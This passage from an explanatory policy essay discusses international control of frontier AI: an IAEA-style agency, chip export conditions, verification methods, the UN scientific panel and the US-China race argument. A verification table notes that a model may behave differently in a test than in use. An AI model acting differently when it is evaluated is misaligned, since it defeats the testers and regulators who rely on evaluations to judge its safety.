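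Britain has strong technical staff but little legal power. Its voluntary testing places very little burden on companies and has given the government expertise. However, a foreign developer that stopped cooperating would break no British law on frontier AI. Most leading developers are American, and Britain has less leverage over them than the EU, which has a much larger market.

### An atomic agency for AI

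One country's AI rules do little to control development in a country that has none. People who want international control usually take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. Since 1957 it has both promoted civilian nuclear power and checked that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out how an AI version could work.

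Each country would first regulate its own developers, who would notify the government before a very large training run, submit a risk assessment and let independent testers examine the model. An International AI Agency, developed from the existing network of government AI institutes, would then check whether each national system works. Under a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, only countries with a certified system could import the most advanced AI chips.

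Aviation has used certification of this sort for decades. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses foreign aviation regulators, so it doesn't have to inspect every foreign aircraft itself. If a regulator falls short, its country's airlines cannot add flights to the United States. The agency downgraded Mexico in 2021 and restored its rating in 2023, after Mexico improved its oversight.

Chips are a promising point of control because so few companies make them. Each type of equipment on one list of sensitive nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Belfield also cites a projection that the largest training run of 2030 could use about five gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people, so it would be hard to hide.

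He acknowledges that the plan becomes much less attractive if developers learn to train powerful models with less computation, which is already happening. If the computation needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 1,600 in four years. Chip controls could delay the spread of a dangerous ability by a few years but not prevent it.

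Inspectors would find some claims much easier to check than others:

| What a country claims | How inspectors could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| It has no secret giant data centre | Satellite images, electricity use, a registry of chip sales | Smuggled chips spread over many small sites |
| A declared data centre is not running a secret training project | Usage reports, and unpredictable puzzles that only an idle chip could solve in time | Needs chips that owners cannot tamper with |
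| Its regulator enforces the rules | Interviews, staff numbers, records of past decisions | A tidy file can hide a timid regulator |
| A declared model is safe | Independent testing | The model may behave differently in a test |
| It has not copied a rival's model | Almost nothing | Copying leaves the original in place |

The biggest difference between AI and uranium, which inspectors can weigh, is that a trained model can be stolen by copying its files. In 2024 Belfield noted that no AI company had security likely to stop criminal gangs, let alone a foreign state. A country could skip the monitored training run and steal the trained model.

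The IAEA's record is mixed. It missed Iraq's secret weapons programme until after the 1991 war, which led to stronger inspection powers. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors and built a bomb. The agency's board found in September 2005 that Iran had broken its obligations, but the UN Security Council did not impose sanctions until 15 months later. At the pace METR has measured, the length of tasks AI can complete would double about four times in that period. Members of an AI agency would need to agree on penalties in advance, so that enforcement would not have to wait for a Security Council vote, which a permanent member could veto.

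The agency would also promote and regulate the technology, as the US Atomic Energy Commission did before Congress split it up. Belfield gives it both roles because he thinks countries without frontier developers need some benefit from joining. He also describes a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models together in secure facilities. Such a project could be safer than a race between companies, but the governments that owned it would also have to decide whether to stop it.

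### What the UN panel can do

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members assess the evidence without telling governments what to do, and the panel has no power to inspect laboratories or issue orders. The nearest precedent is the UN's climate panel, which gave governments a shared account of the science, but emissions kept rising.

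Scientific advice had more effect under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Expert panels reported regularly, and governments used the reports to tighten the limits several times. The treaty also restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, and eventually every country joined. Agreement was easier than it would be for AI because there were few producers and they could sell substitutes. Still, governments could link scientific findings to decisions in the same way, by agreeing beforehand that a finding from the AI panel, such as its September conclusion on loss of control, would oblige them to meet within weeks and vote on new limits.

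### Why rivals might join, and why they might not

Suppose two countries each value joint restraint at 3 points and an open race at 1, because a race is dangerous for both. A country that secretly races while the other holds back gets 5, but if inspectors catch it, the open race resumes and it gets 1. Cheating is then the better choice unless the inspectors have more than a 50% chance of catching it. If a country caught cheating also loses its supply of chips, so that being caught is worth –1, a detection chance above one in three is enough to deter it. Inspections therefore don't have to be perfect, and a penalty can lower the detection rate they need.

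The example assumes that both governments prefer joint restraint to an open race. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated, or that it will win, has no reason to sign. In September 2025 a White House official told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI. Two months earlier, China had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, possibly with headquarters in Shanghai, so it seems willing to join an international body, at least one based in China.

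Chips work as an incentive only if a country must meet safety conditions to get them. American policy on selling chips to China has gone back and forth without attaching such conditions. According to Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped by then and Nvidia has since halted deliveries of the model concerned. Congress is now considering a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China. Either unconditional sales or a permanent ban would give up the bargaining power that Belfield's agreement depends on, because China's access to the chips would not depend on whether it built a safety regime. Chinese companies are also improving their own chips, so the offer of American ones will be a weaker incentive each year.

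### Do domestic rules hand the lead to China?

Opponents of American AI rules argue that slowing the United States would let China win. This is true only if the rules slow American research significantly and Chinese developers keep their pace.

Disclosure laws fail the first condition, because publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents takes only a few staff, and no frontier developer has shown that California's law delayed a model. A review before release also fails it, because research continues during the review. A long wait before internal use meets the first condition but perhaps not the second, because Chinese developers learn from American models. The earlier estimates suggested that the United States could accept a wait of two or three months on its own, but not a pause of several years.

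A common reply, made in Obsolete, is that China regulates AI more strictly than the United States and has still narrowed the gap. This shows that regulation is not always fatal. It is weaker evidence about rules for training, because China's strictest requirements apply to what the public sees, not to work inside laboratories. Opponents of regulation often cite Europe, which has strict rules and few frontier developers. But Europe was already behind when the EU began to enforce its rules on general-purpose models in August 2026, so those rules cannot have caused its lag.

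The number of chips China can buy probably matters more than any safety law now in force. One of the largest American data centres for AI opened in 2024 with about 100,000 chips, and the sales to China approved by May would have been enough to fill almost nine data centres of that size. The American administration was ready to allow these sales, even though it had opposed state safety laws for the sake of the AI race.

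Foreign developers should face the same duties as American ones when they sell to Americans. The FRONTIER Act's definition covers any company in "interstate or foreign commerce", which on paper includes Chinese companies, though fines would be hard to collect in Beijing. If strict rules applied in practice only to American companies, some customers would switch to models that nobody had checked.

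Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, says he hears competition with China used as an argument against safety rules, but he sees it as a reason to discuss safety with China. He plans a bill to let American laboratories, universities and think tanks work with Chinese counterparts on shared safety measures, tests and verification methods, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Shared tests would not bind either government, and joint work could leak useful knowledge to a rival. But inspectors cannot verify an agreement until both sides accept the same measurements, and scientists can start developing those before the governments trust each other.
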